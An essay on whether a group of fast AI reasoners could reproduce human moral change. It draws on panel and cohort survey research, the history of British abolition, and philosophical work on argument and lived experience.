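A human society replaces its members about forty times in a thousand years, and each generation takes for granted some views that its grandparents rejected. A group of a thousand AI reasoners that thinks for a thousand subjective years keeps the same members throughout. Such a group could reproduce the process of human moral change if opinion changes mainly because people hear arguments and change their minds, but not if it changes mainly through generational replacement, no matter how long the reasoners argue.

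In 1972 more than 40 per cent of US adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the long-running General Social Survey (GSS) dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, use this example to ask how such changes happen. The supporters may have changed their minds, or they may have died. Most surveys question a new sample each time, but a *panel* survey interviews the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals changed their minds.

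### Telling changed minds from passing moods

Kiley and Vaisey compare two models of how a person answers the same question over the years. In the *active updating* model, the answer at time *t* is the previous answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since:

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *v*<sub>*t*</sub>

A new experience moves the person's baseline, and the next experience moves it from there. In the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a fixed tendency *U*, and events push the answer away from it only for a while:

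*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *U* + *v*<sub>*t*</sub>

Telling these apart takes three interviews. Suppose a woman agrees in her first interview that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a stay-at-home mother, but disagrees in her second. If she is updating, the best guess for her third answer is "disagree", because her first answer no longer matters. If her disposition is settled, both answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best guess is halfway between them. Leaving aside a constant and a scaling factor, Kiley and Vaisey predict the third answer as *φ* times the second plus (1 − *φ*) times the first. A *φ* close to 1 indicates updating, and a *φ* of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions.

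They applied this test to 183 questions from GSS panels that ran between 2006 and 2014, with interviews about two years apart. About 40 per cent of the questions showed no sign of updating, and most of the others showed only a little. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, on prominent issues such as gay rights, and in public behaviour such as going to church.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same questions with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They analysed three panels separately, giving 536 data sets. A settled dispositions model fitted best in 71 per cent of these and an updating model in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. Sixty-nine questions favoured settled dispositions in every panel. Only three favoured updating in every panel: reading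 newspapers, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until somebody removes it. On questions about gender, 89 per cent of the data sets favoured settled dispositions.

The two studies agree less closely than their conclusions suggest. In the first, around 60 per cent of questions showed at least some updating, compared with 16 per cent of data sets in the second. One reason for the difference is that the first study pooled the panels, which makes it easier to detect a small number of people who really changed. Neither method can estimate how many people really changed.

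Vaisey and Kiley conclude that most of these dispositions form before adulthood, but a four-year panel supports only the weaker claim that most of them were stable during those four years. Someone who rethought her politics at 35 and joined the panel at 45 would count as settled. The respondents were also living ordinary lives rather than trying to reflect, so their stability shows little about what they would think after years of careful argument.

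### Splitting a trend in two

Surveys that question new samples each time cover a much longer period, and a method by the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh can divide their trends into intracohort change and cohort replacement. It starts with a regression that predicts people's answers from the survey year and their birth year.

- Intracohort change is the survey-year coefficient multiplied by the length of the period. The coefficient estimates how much opinion moves each year among people born at the same time.
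- Cohort replacement is the birth-year coefficient multiplied by the rise in the population's average year of birth. The coefficient estimates how much people's answers in the same survey differ for each year between their births.

Researchers have often studied US opinion on same-sex relationships and marriage in this way. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) reports that earlier studies found change within cohorts to be much more important than cohort replacement. One of those studies was *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006* (Baunach, 2011).

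To see whether the balance had shifted over time, Kranjac and Wagmiller applied the method to a GSS question asked since 1973, whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. Between 2002 and 2018, the share of people who answered "not wrong at all" rose by 1.31 points a year within cohorts, or 21 points over the 16 years. The share was also 0.56 points higher for each later year of birth, and the average year of birth rose by nearly 15 years, which added about 8 points.

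| Period | Total change, in points | Intracohort change | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The parts don't add up exactly to the totals, because opinion did not move in straight lines. The fit is especially poor for the first period, where the two parts nearly cancel out although acceptance rose by 3.5 points. Still, replacement moved opinion in the same direction throughout, by between a quarter and half a point a year, while intracohort change was negative at first and then much faster than replacement.

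Replacement is slow because few people enter or leave the adult population in any year. By the 2002–2018 estimate, people born 60 years apart differ in acceptance by about 34 points. If 1.5 per cent of adults die each year and people born 60 years later take their place, acceptance rises by about half a point a year. At that rate, the 47-point increase would have taken over 90 years, rather than the 45 it took.

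The method has other limits. People grow older over the period, so an effect of ageing can show up in either part. Intracohort change is also a net figure, so it would be zero if equal numbers of people had changed their minds in opposite directions. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for education, religious attendance and other population characteristics, the replacement part for the whole period shrank by 46 per cent. A good deal of it may therefore reflect ways later cohorts differ from earlier ones, such as having more schooling.

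*Sexual prejudice declined across generational cohorts and genders*, which used yearly assessments from 2014 to 2024, also found that prejudice fell in every birth cohort of women and in 11 of 12 cohorts of men. The views of men born between 1991 and 1995 stayed about the same.

### An unusual case

Same-sex marriage is a poor guide to how opinion normally changes. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared trends in 483 attitudes from the General Social Survey and 187 from a series of US election studies, and found that none had changed more, or faster, than approval of same-sex marriage, which rose from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016.

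Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, looks more broadly at 283 GSS variables from 1972 to 2018, covering behaviour as well as opinions. Differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them for 195 variables (69 per cent). Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60 per cent of the variables, and more conservative on 5 per cent. Hout measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well birth cohort predicts people's answers after accounting for survey year, and how well survey year predicts them after accounting for cohort.

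| Subject of the question | Differences between cohorts | Changes within cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether parents should marry | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Whether premarital sex is wrong | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Whether same-sex relations are wrong | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Whether to allow same-sex marriage | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Confidence in Congress | 0.11 | 0.25 |

For same-sex relations, Hout finds that differences between cohorts matter more, although Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute most of the trend to change within cohorts. The results are compatible because they measure different things. Hout compares people whose births span more than a century, while replacement over 45 years moved the average year of birth by only about 41 years. The oldest and youngest cohorts can therefore differ greatly even if most of the trend comes from people changing their minds. Hout also thinks that researchers should use straight-line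 models such as Firebaugh's with caution, if at all.

Premarital sex and marriage before parenthood fit the generational account much better. Cohabitation shows how trends within age groups can mislead. In the United States, it has stopped growing among younger adults but has risen rapidly among people over 50. Part of that rise may come from later generations bringing more relaxed attitudes into old age, rather than from older people changing their ways, since a 55-year-old in 1994 was born in 1939 and a 55-year-old in 2022 was born in 1967.

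Opinion on abortion fits neither account of steady change. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* reports minimal differences between US generations and larger ones between survey years, so people evidently changed their minds. Opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and more conservative again around 2000, and has since drifted in a liberal direction.

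How easily people can discuss a subject may also affect how opinions on it change. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* bases the finding in its title on surveys from several countries. If awkwardness keeps people from changing their minds, a private and patient AI adviser might speed up change on the subjects where humans have had to wait for a new generation. That is a hopeful guess, since people may also avoid a subject because they don't want to change their minds about it.

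### What longer panels add

Four years may be too short to see adults change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panel studies, some of which followed people for decades. Lersch's model gives each person a starting point and a trend, so views can drift slowly through life. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that this model best fitted 297 of Lersch's 428 questions, while a model of settled dispositions best fitted 112 and a model of active updating best fitted none.

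Adults do change in lasting ways, but the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If everyone moved in the same direction at that pace for fifty years, an evenly divided population would end up split about 64 to 36, assuming views follow a bell curve. That would be an important but slow moral change, and in practice people often move in opposite directions.

Edelmann and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much people change rather than ask whether they do. They analysed 609 questions from seven panels in five countries, setting aside short-term fluctuation and measurement error. Change during the panel accounted for a median of 9 per cent of the remaining variation, and never more than 26 per cent. Stable differences between people accounted for the rest. Those differences include the effects of everything that happened to people before the panel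 began, not just in childhood.

They also compared Americans with and without a college degree. On more than 80 per cent of the GSS questions, lasting change accounted for less of the variation among graduates than among non-graduates. Most of the gaps were under two percentage points, but they don't support the idea that education makes adults more willing to revise their opinions.

### Funerals in science

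The physicist Max Planck thought that even scientists rarely persuade their opponents. He wrote that a new truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right about scientists, who argue as part of their work and can run experiments, persuasion seems unlikely to change many minds in ethics.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died while active in research. They compared 3,076 small fields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists had survived. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison fields, while papers by other scientists rose by 8.6 per cent, enough to make up for the collaborators' decline within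 five years. The papers by these other scientists drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

This supports only part of Planck's remark. The newcomers were mostly scientists from other fields, and not necessarily young. Outsiders seem to have stayed out because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, not because the star controlled money or journals, although fewer entered where the star's collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies had found little evidence that older scientists resist revolutionary ideas more than younger ones. They also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and moral philosophy is certainly one.

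If most members of a group of AI reasoners defer to the most impressive one, or are copies of it, the group may never consider rival ideas. A project could address this without retiring any members, by running separate groups that cannot see the leading group's conclusions until they have reached their own.

### Starting new generations of reasoners

A project could also imitate generational turnover by retiring its reasoners at intervals and training new ones. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, a generation of 25 subjective years lasts about nine days, so forty generations fit into one calendar year. Turnover might matter most for emulations, if their minds become less flexible with subjective age. None of the survey evidence is about AI, so applying it here is partly guesswork.

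Turnover shifts the average view only if newcomers differ systematically from those they replace. Human cohorts differ because they grow up in different circumstances, but a project would have to create such differences itself. If it trained every generation on the same library, each would be a fresh sample of what that library tends to produce, so the average would vary between generations without a trend. Comparing the samples would still help reveal path dependence, but it would not reproduce forty generations of human history.

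Training each generation on its predecessors' writings would let both ideas and mistakes accumulate. A bias that grew by 5 per cent with each generation would be seven times as large after forty generations. News from the outside world might correct some errors, but only one year of it would arrive during the thousand-year reflection.

Whoever chose the training material would have more influence than any parent or school has ever had. Children learn from families, teachers and friends who disagree with one another, and nobody controls the whole mixture, but a developer could control nearly all of an AI's training material and discard the results it disliked. If a developer trained 100 reasoners whose views varied randomly along a bell curve and kept the one it liked best, that reasoner would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. At the average pace in Lersch's data,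 a person would need more than 350 years to move that far.

This selection could happen unintentionally. Staff would presumably delete a generation that seemed to have gone wrong, and one that had discovered a serious moral error in its creators' society might seem that way. Slave owners would have seen a class of pupils who all became abolitionists as a failure of teaching. Developers could reduce the danger by fixing the training material in advance and keeping every generation's conclusions, or by letting groups with different values train their own reasoners, though someone would still have to decide which groups took part.

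### A human limit or a missing safeguard

A language model whose trained parameters stay fixed fits the settled dispositions model rather well, even though it has no childhood. An argument can change its answers within a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same baseline. Giving the model a lasting memory, or training it further on its own conclusions, brings it closer to active updating. Developers can therefore largely choose how settled an AI's views are.

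Whether persuasion has lasting effects matters more for fast reasoners because they meet more arguments. Considering 10,000 serious arguments might take a person a lifetime and a fast AI an afternoon. Suppose each argument moves a view by 0.1 standard deviations in a random direction, and a fixed share of the movement lasts. After 10,000 arguments, a reasoner that keeps all of the movement will typically be 10 standard deviations from where it began, while one that keeps 1 per cent will typically be 0.1 away.

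This kind of stubbornness protects against bad arguments, including manipulative ones, but it slows the effect of good arguments by the same proportion. A designer would want a reasoner that changes its views more in response to better arguments, but building one requires a way to tell which arguments are better. Without that, slow change at least gives others time to notice that something is going wrong.

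Settled views also protect a society in a way they don't protect an individual, by keeping a fashionable idea from winning everyone over quickly. Generations formed their views under different conditions, so the idea has to survive among people who remember life without it. However, people who suffer under a mistaken moral view may have to wait for its supporters to die. A population of AI reasoners trained at the same time on the same material would avoid that wait, but it would also have no older generation to object to new ideas.

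The human population that receives the conclusions will also have changed little, since only about 1 or 2 per cent of adults will be replaced in the year it takes fast reasoners to go through forty generations. If accepting an unfamiliar moral view depends on having grown up with it, almost none of the people who have to decide on ratification will have done so.

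## Whether arguments or material and social conditions set the pace

An AI project could work through moral arguments a thousand times faster than people do, but it could not speed up a harvest, an election or a war except by simulating one. How much it could shorten a moral change depends on how much of the time people spent arguing and how much they spent waiting for material or social conditions to change.

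Suppose a change took *T* years, and a share *m* of that time went on waiting for outside events. At a speed-up factor of *k*, the same change would take

*mT* + (1 − *m*)*T*/*k*

years. Britain's organised campaign against slavery took 46 years, from 1787 to 1833. If those years consisted entirely of argument, a factor of 1,000 would reduce them to 17 days. If a tenth of them went on waiting, the campaign would still take more than four and a half years, and if half did, 23 years.

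### How Britain ended slavery

Objections to slavery are very old. Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told 80,000 Hours that jurists in a long Latin legal tradition considered slavery contrary to natural law but accepted it as a custom of nations. In the mid-16th century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave Native Americans. Slaves escaped and rebelled whenever they could. But before the 18th century, free critics attacked particular practices in particular places, and none organised a lasting campaign to end slavery everywhere.

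In 1772 an English court ruled in the Somerset case that slaveholders could not ship slaves out of the country. According to the historian Orville Vernon Burton, much of the public wrongly concluded that the judgment had abolished slavery, which continued to flourish in the West Indies. Quakers set up the first British abolitionist organisation in 1783, and a national committee against the slave trade followed in 1787. The death of the prime minister, William Pitt, brought in a short-lived government that included several long-standing opponents of the trade. Soon afterwards, in 1807, Parliament banned the trade, but not slavery itself. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more people the vote and produced a Parliament much more open to abolitionists. The next year, that Parliament passed emancipation and paid slaveholders for the people they had owned.

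There are two delays to explain. Well over a thousand years passed between the first recorded objections to slavery and the first organised campaign against it, and another 46 years passed between the start of that campaign and emancipation.

### Whether slavery had stopped paying

Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), gave an economic explanation for Parliament's acts abolishing the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. He argued that profits from slavery helped to start British industry, and that industrialists then turned against slavery because it no longer served their interests. If he was right, the arguments against slavery had little effect while it was profitable, and developing them faster would not have helped.

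Later research has tended to contradict this theory. An essay in The New York Review of Books cites the historian Seymour Drescher, who called the abolition of the slave trade in 1807 "econocide" because it went against Britain's economic interests. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Brown says that slavery was still flourishing in many British colonies in 1833 and could have grown. He knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up because it had become unprofitable. He acknowledges that slavery had weakened in some places, such as Barbados, and thinks historians have yet to settle how abolition was connected with industrialisation.

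A weaker economic explanation is still consistent with this evidence. People may find it hard to condemn an institution seriously until they can imagine doing without it, and people in a country full of wage labourers could imagine an economy without slaves more easily than ancient Romans could. In the 1820s more Britons came to believe that free labour was morally better and perhaps cheaper. Slaveholders replied that free workers would not do the work, and Brown thinks the slaveholders were largely right. Believing that an alternative existed may have mattered more than whether the belief was accurate. This explanation would account for the thousand-year delay better than the 46-year one, since wage labour was already common in Britain when the campaign began.

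### When it became useful to oppose slavery

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Brown emphasises the gap between holding a moral view and acting on it. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks people know to be cruel and unnecessary but do anyway. In his view, recognising that slavery was wrong never took much moral insight, but influential people in Britain lacked a reason to act against it.

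The quarrel between Britain and its American colonies made slavery a political issue. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for slavery, though neither side did much about it at first. After Britain lost the war, some of its elite wondered what had gone wrong with the empire. According to the Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital*, an episode about Brown's book of that name, abolition gave Britons one way to restore their moral standing. It also required little sacrifice from most of them, because the slaves were overseas. Hundreds of thousands signed petitions. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important English campaigner, was in his early twenties and hoped to make a name for himself.

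On this account, the long delay ended when condemning slavery became useful, and the shorter delay depended on changes of government that had almost nothing to do with slavery. Better arguments in 1700 would have persuaded people who were already uncomfortable with slavery but still had no reason to act.

Advocates of compression can reasonably reply that Brown's history explains when a society acted, whereas fast reflection is meant to find out what is right. If the wrongness of slavery was easy to see, a reasoner with no plantation or career to protect could have seen it in antiquity. This reply moves the difficulty to ratification, when people who do have such interests must accept the answer. It also relies on hindsight. The ancient world produced many moral arguments, most of them now forgotten, and we pick out the ones against slavery because we know that view later prevailed.

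### Resistance by the people who suffered

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that even sincere reasoners go wrong when they benefit from the practice they are judging. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture in which she tells the story of John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was a deeply religious slave-ship captain who had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

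Anderson gives a more troubling example in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). The 18th-century philosopher Condorcet opposed slavery and wanted women to have equal rights at once, because any delay would violate those rights. He agreed that slaves' rights were being violated too, but he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most of them enslaved for decades. He worried that immediate freedom would ruin slaveholders and the economy. He had the right principle but, in Anderson's view, applied it with a bias.

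Anderson (2015) thinks *contention* corrects such biases. She uses the term for complaints, protests and refusals that stop the powerful from carrying on as usual. Slaves broke tools, left plantations without permission and fled. Their escapes were also evidence against slaveholders' claim that slaves were happier than free workers in the North, since slaves kept escaping north and no free workers went south asking to be enslaved. By contrast, she finds that standard philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, largely failed against the racism of the slaveholding United States.

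Disputes continued after emancipation, as Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried different systems of free labour (Anderson 2014, *The Quest for Free Labor*). Former slaves contested the terms, and their objections helped determine what people understood by freedom. Abolitionists could not have worked this out for them. According to Brown, hardly any British abolitionists asked slaves what they wanted, and nearly all expected them to keep doing the same work after emancipation.

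If Anderson is right, legal change lags behind good arguments until the people who suffer under an institution can make it unworkable. That fits Haiti, where an uprising that began in 1791 destroyed slavery in the richest slave colony in the Americas. It fits Britain less well, since most of the campaigners there were neither slaves nor slaveholders. Free people can evidently take up someone else's cause, even if they misunderstand part of it.

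This matters for groups that cannot resist at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot strike or organise. Future generations and some kinds of digital mind will not be able to either. Since these groups will never be able to resist, the best anyone can do is reason on their behalf. The Sentience Institute has studied the British antislavery campaign for lessons that opponents of animal farming could use. This assumes that a movement can succeed with advocates alone.

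### Honour and foot-binding

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah observes that the arguments against duelling, foot-binding and slavery were familiar well before these practices ended. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he attributes their fairly rapid end to a change in what people considered honourable.

Chinese families had bound their daughters' feet for centuries to keep them small, which caused lasting pain and disability. Critics had long pointed this out. In Appiah's account, the change came in the late 19th century, when educated Chinese began to see the custom as a national disgrace in the eyes of the world. A family that stopped alone still risked leaving its daughter unmarried, so families joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom then collapsed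 within a few decades.

Appiah wants campaigners to use honour in the same way against the "honour killing" of women. Four knowledgeable friends of the reviewer all thought honour was nearly obsolete, but Brown's evidence suggests it still influenced people in Britain around 1800, when opposing the slave trade became a mark of personal and national virtue. Honour explains the speed of the final collapse better than its timing, because it doesn't explain why people began to care what a particular audience thought when they did.

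### Whether abolition could have failed

MacAskill relies on Brown's research to argue that moral progress is fragile. According to 80,000 Hours, Brown treats the fact that a persistent movement to ban slavery started only once in history as a clue that abolition was not inevitable. If it had been, we should expect several independent movements, so that another could have succeeded if one failed.

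That inference is weaker than it looks. No society had industrialised before the 18th century, so the lack of earlier abolition movements fits equally well with the theory that industrial societies tend to produce them. After 1815 Britain used diplomacy and its navy to push other countries into ending their slave trades, so there is effectively only one independent case, and we can't tell what the other countries would have done on their own.

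Brown has not always described the likelihood of abolition in the same way. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the 19th century were "very unlikely". In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he denied only that today's consensus against slavery was inevitable, and said he was not calling it unlikely. He consistently treats the emergence of an antislavery movement as the most uncertain step. Once a movement existed and every generation had to fight over slavery, some legal attack on it became far more likely. If Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

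On the contingent view, no set amount of time has to pass between a moral argument and a change in the law. Slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century, as Brown believes, or Britain could have ended it sooner.

### Values that suit an economy

Structural theories make much firmer predictions about where values are heading. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that as people become richer and more secure, they worry less about economic stability and care more about self-expression and individual rights. The World Values Survey, which he helped to build, supports a trend of this kind. As Forethought summarises it, societies move from traditional to secular values as they industrialise, and from "survival" to "self-expression" values as they shift to knowledge work.

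The historian Ian Morris covers a much longer period in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way a society obtains its energy largely determines which values work for it. Foragers own too little to sustain big inequalities. Farming societies depend on hierarchy and often on forced labour. Societies that burn fossil fuels do better with many free workers and consumers, so they come to favour equality. If he is right, arguments against slavery would have little success in an agrarian empire, however good they were, but would succeed quickly in an industrial one.

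When 80,000 Hours asked Brown whether he gave any credence to explanations like Inglehart's, he replied, "Not at all." Rome was rich and had vast numbers of slaves, the wealthiest European nations of the 18th century were deeply committed to slavery, and the industrial powers of the late 19th century used their wealth to conquer colonies. Rome fits Morris's theory because its economy was agrarian, but the colonial empires are harder for either theory to explain. Brown also thinks causation often ran the other way. The campaign for women's rights grew directly out of antislavery, and disgust at the whipping of slaves helped turn people against flogging in the Royal Navy.

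MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if the structural theories are right and industrial society produced liberal values, perhaps because liberal societies did better economically, then people should not expect the trend to continue once AI does the work and human labour loses its economic value. They consider two other explanations, and neither guarantees further progress. The spread of liberal values may have been contingent, and would have gone differently if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Or countries may have grown more alike because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely. Industry has also brought new wrongs, such as factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

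The structural theories are therefore a reason to doubt slow reflection as well as fast. People who spent centuries reflecting in an economy that no longer needed workers might stop believing in equality without hearing a good argument against it. Reflection that finished before the economy changed would avoid this, but it would start from the values that happened to suit industrial society.

### Which arguments gain ground

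Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling's *moral argument theory* gives arguments a much larger role. It divides them into *individualizing* arguments, which appeal to harm, fairness and liberty, and *binding* arguments, which appeal to loyalty, authority and purity. Individualizing arguments carry weight with nearly everyone, but binding arguments do so only with people the theory calls moral conservatives. An opinion has an *argument advantage* if individualizing arguments support it better than the opposite opinion. The theory predicts that such an opinion will spread, even if nothing else in society changes.

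The mathematical model works as follows. Let *q* be the share of liberals in the population, *l* and *c* the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion, and *p* the share of everyone who holds it. In each period a person meets someone else's argument with probability *d*. If it supports the opposite opinion, the person switches with probability *s*, except that liberals who already hold the favoured opinion switch with the lower probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the argument advantage. The changes in each period are then:

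- among liberals, *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]
- among conservatives, *ds*(*p* − *c*)

Weighting these by group size and adding them gives the change in the whole population, which simplifies to *a* × *d* × *s* × *q* × *l* × (1 − *p*). The other switches cancel out. The entire trend comes from liberals who hear an argument against the favoured opinion and keep it anyway. Conservatives then follow because they hear the favoured opinion more often.

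Suppose half the population is liberal, half of each group holds the opinion, *a* is 0.5, and *ds* is 0.1 a year. The opinion gains about 0.6 percentage points in the first year. If people exchanged arguments faster, the gain would come proportionally sooner, because nothing in the model depends on outside events. The panel evidence that few adults change their minds for good does not rule out the model, since a small number of lasting switches is enough to produce a trend.

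In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on 33 moral issues, using surveys from 94 societies. They asked 965 people in the United States and Greece how well various kinds of argument supported each side of an issue. They used the answers to calculate each opinion's argument advantage, then compared it with the opinion's change in popularity around the world. The correlation was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between issues. In two preregistered analyses of smaller sets, the correlation was 0.87 for 10 issues and 0.54 for 15. Opinions with more support from binding arguments tended to become less popular.

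The table gives some of the results. The odds of an opinion are the share of people who hold it divided by the share who do not.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Odds after ten years, as a multiple of the starting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | +0.57 | 1.90 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | +0.47 | 0.79 |
| Divorce can be justified | +0.44 | 1.43 |
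| Taking soft drugs can be justified | +0.23 | 1.70 |
| Abortion can be justified | +0.20 | 1.27 |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | 1.15 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | 0.68 |

The theory's predictions fail most clearly for immigrants' rights. Strimling and colleagues suggest the reason is that migration has increased and people worry about its economic effects, which the theory does not account for. Acceptance of beating children also moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted, though data on it came from only 35 countries.

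The correlation does not prove that arguments caused the trends. The participants rated the arguments after most of the change had happened, and people who live in a society that accepts homosexuality may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for it. Models trained only on old texts might one day show whether people in the past would have given similar ratings. Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found, according to PsyPost, that people debating women's control over their own bodies often use harm arguments strategically to defend a position they already hold. Some of this is compatible with the theory, because an insincere argument may still persuade a listener. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports an experiment with 375 people that tested which arguments persuade whom on nine issues. Individualizing arguments were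 generally more persuasive.

Forecasts are a stricter test of the theory. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published predictions in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* before the General Social Survey released its 2021 data. The predictions got the direction of change right for 68 per cent of 60 opinions, compared with 60 per cent for extending past trends. But their typical error was 5.4 percentage points, hardly better than the 5.7 from assuming no change. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had probably affected 14 of the opinions, which concerned race, policing, or free speech for racists and for advocates of military rule. Without these, the predictions got the direction right for 76 per cent, and their typical error fell to 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for no change. The survey had also moved online during the pandemic, and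 its response rate had dropped from 60 to 17 per cent.

Over three years, two dramatic events may have mattered more than the steady effect of arguments. Arguments should matter more over longer periods, because their effects accumulate. When Strimling and colleagues applied the method to the years from 2010 to 2018, its predictions were typically off by 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 points for a prediction of no change.

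Material conditions could still determine how fast arguments change opinion. The 2025 study found that opinions with an argument advantage gained ground faster in societies with more moral liberals, and Inglehart's theory implies that security and prosperity make people more liberal. How much people stand to lose probably matters too. Fairness arguments persuaded many British petitioners, who owned no slaves, but few slaveholders. They have worked well for gay rights, which took nothing from most voters, but badly for immigrants' rights, which many voters expect to pay for. If this pattern is general, arguments alone will be least effective where moral progress requires the most sacrifice.

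### What a fast reflection would miss

| If the pace depended on | A fast reflection would miss |
|---|---|
| Profit, or a visible alternative | How people judge a practice once they no longer rely on it |
| Political usefulness | The rivalries and changes of government that make people act on what they already believe |
| Resistance | Objections from people who have not yet had a chance to refuse |
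| Honour | An audience whose contempt people fear |
| The structure of the economy | The values that would suit an economy nobody has lived in yet |
| Luck | The other ways the same history could have gone, unless the project runs it many times |
| Individualizing arguments | Hardly anything except shocks such as wars and protests |

A project could try to simulate the missing material and social conditions, but someone would have to decide how the simulated economy affects people's values, and Williams, Inglehart and Brown disagree about this. Resistance would be the hardest to simulate. A model of an uprising is informative only if the simulated people object for reasons of their own, and if they can do that, they might also be able to suffer from what they object to.

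Of these accounts, moral argument theory is the most encouraging for compression, but it predicts which opinions will spread, not which are correct. In a population of only moral liberals, with *a* at 0.5 and *ds* at 0.1 a year, an opinion takes about 88 years to rise from 10 per cent support to 90 per cent. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, it takes 32 days. The opinion would spread just as quickly if the fairness argument behind it were bad.

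## What lived experience contributes to moral judgment

Someone who has nursed a dying parent may judge questions about the end of life better than someone who has only read about them. Such experience could help in four ways. It shows people what a situation is like (*acquaintance*), lets them find out whether they can live by their ideals (*trial*), allows those who bear the burdens to report them (*testimony*), and gives people practice in noticing what matters and acting on it (*moral skill*). Fast reasoners would need another way to get each of these.

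### Knowing what a life is like

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul defines a *transformative experience* as one that teaches a person something no description could and also changes something central about what they care about. Someone who had never seen colour, for example, could learn what light blue looks like only by seeing it. Her main example of a transformative experience is becoming a parent. In *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* (2015), she argues that people cannot rationally choose to have a child, or to remain childless, by imagining what parenthood would be like for them.

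If Paul is right, thinking for longer doesn't make up for missing experience. A reasoner who spent a thousand subjective years studying descriptions of parenthood would be like Mary in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows all the physics of colour but has never left a black-and-white room.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several replies. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could start from babysitting and scale up to parenthood. Nomy Arpaly blames poor imagination, because people overlook details. Few have considered, for example, that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. If Arpaly is right, fast reasoners would do well, because more thinking can uncover such details.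 These replies are least convincing for changes such as gaining a new sense, where a person has nothing similar to start from. An AI that has never felt anything might be in that position with pain.

People may be able to judge an experience without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that partial knowledge is often enough to estimate an experience's value. They also imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they see. It seems reasonable to look. Paul answers that people who choose this way are not choosing based on what the experience would be like, and that important personal decisions should rest on values people assign for themselves. Paul's objection matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to have a child, but much less to a government deciding how much to spend on pain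 relief, because other people's reports are enough for many public decisions.

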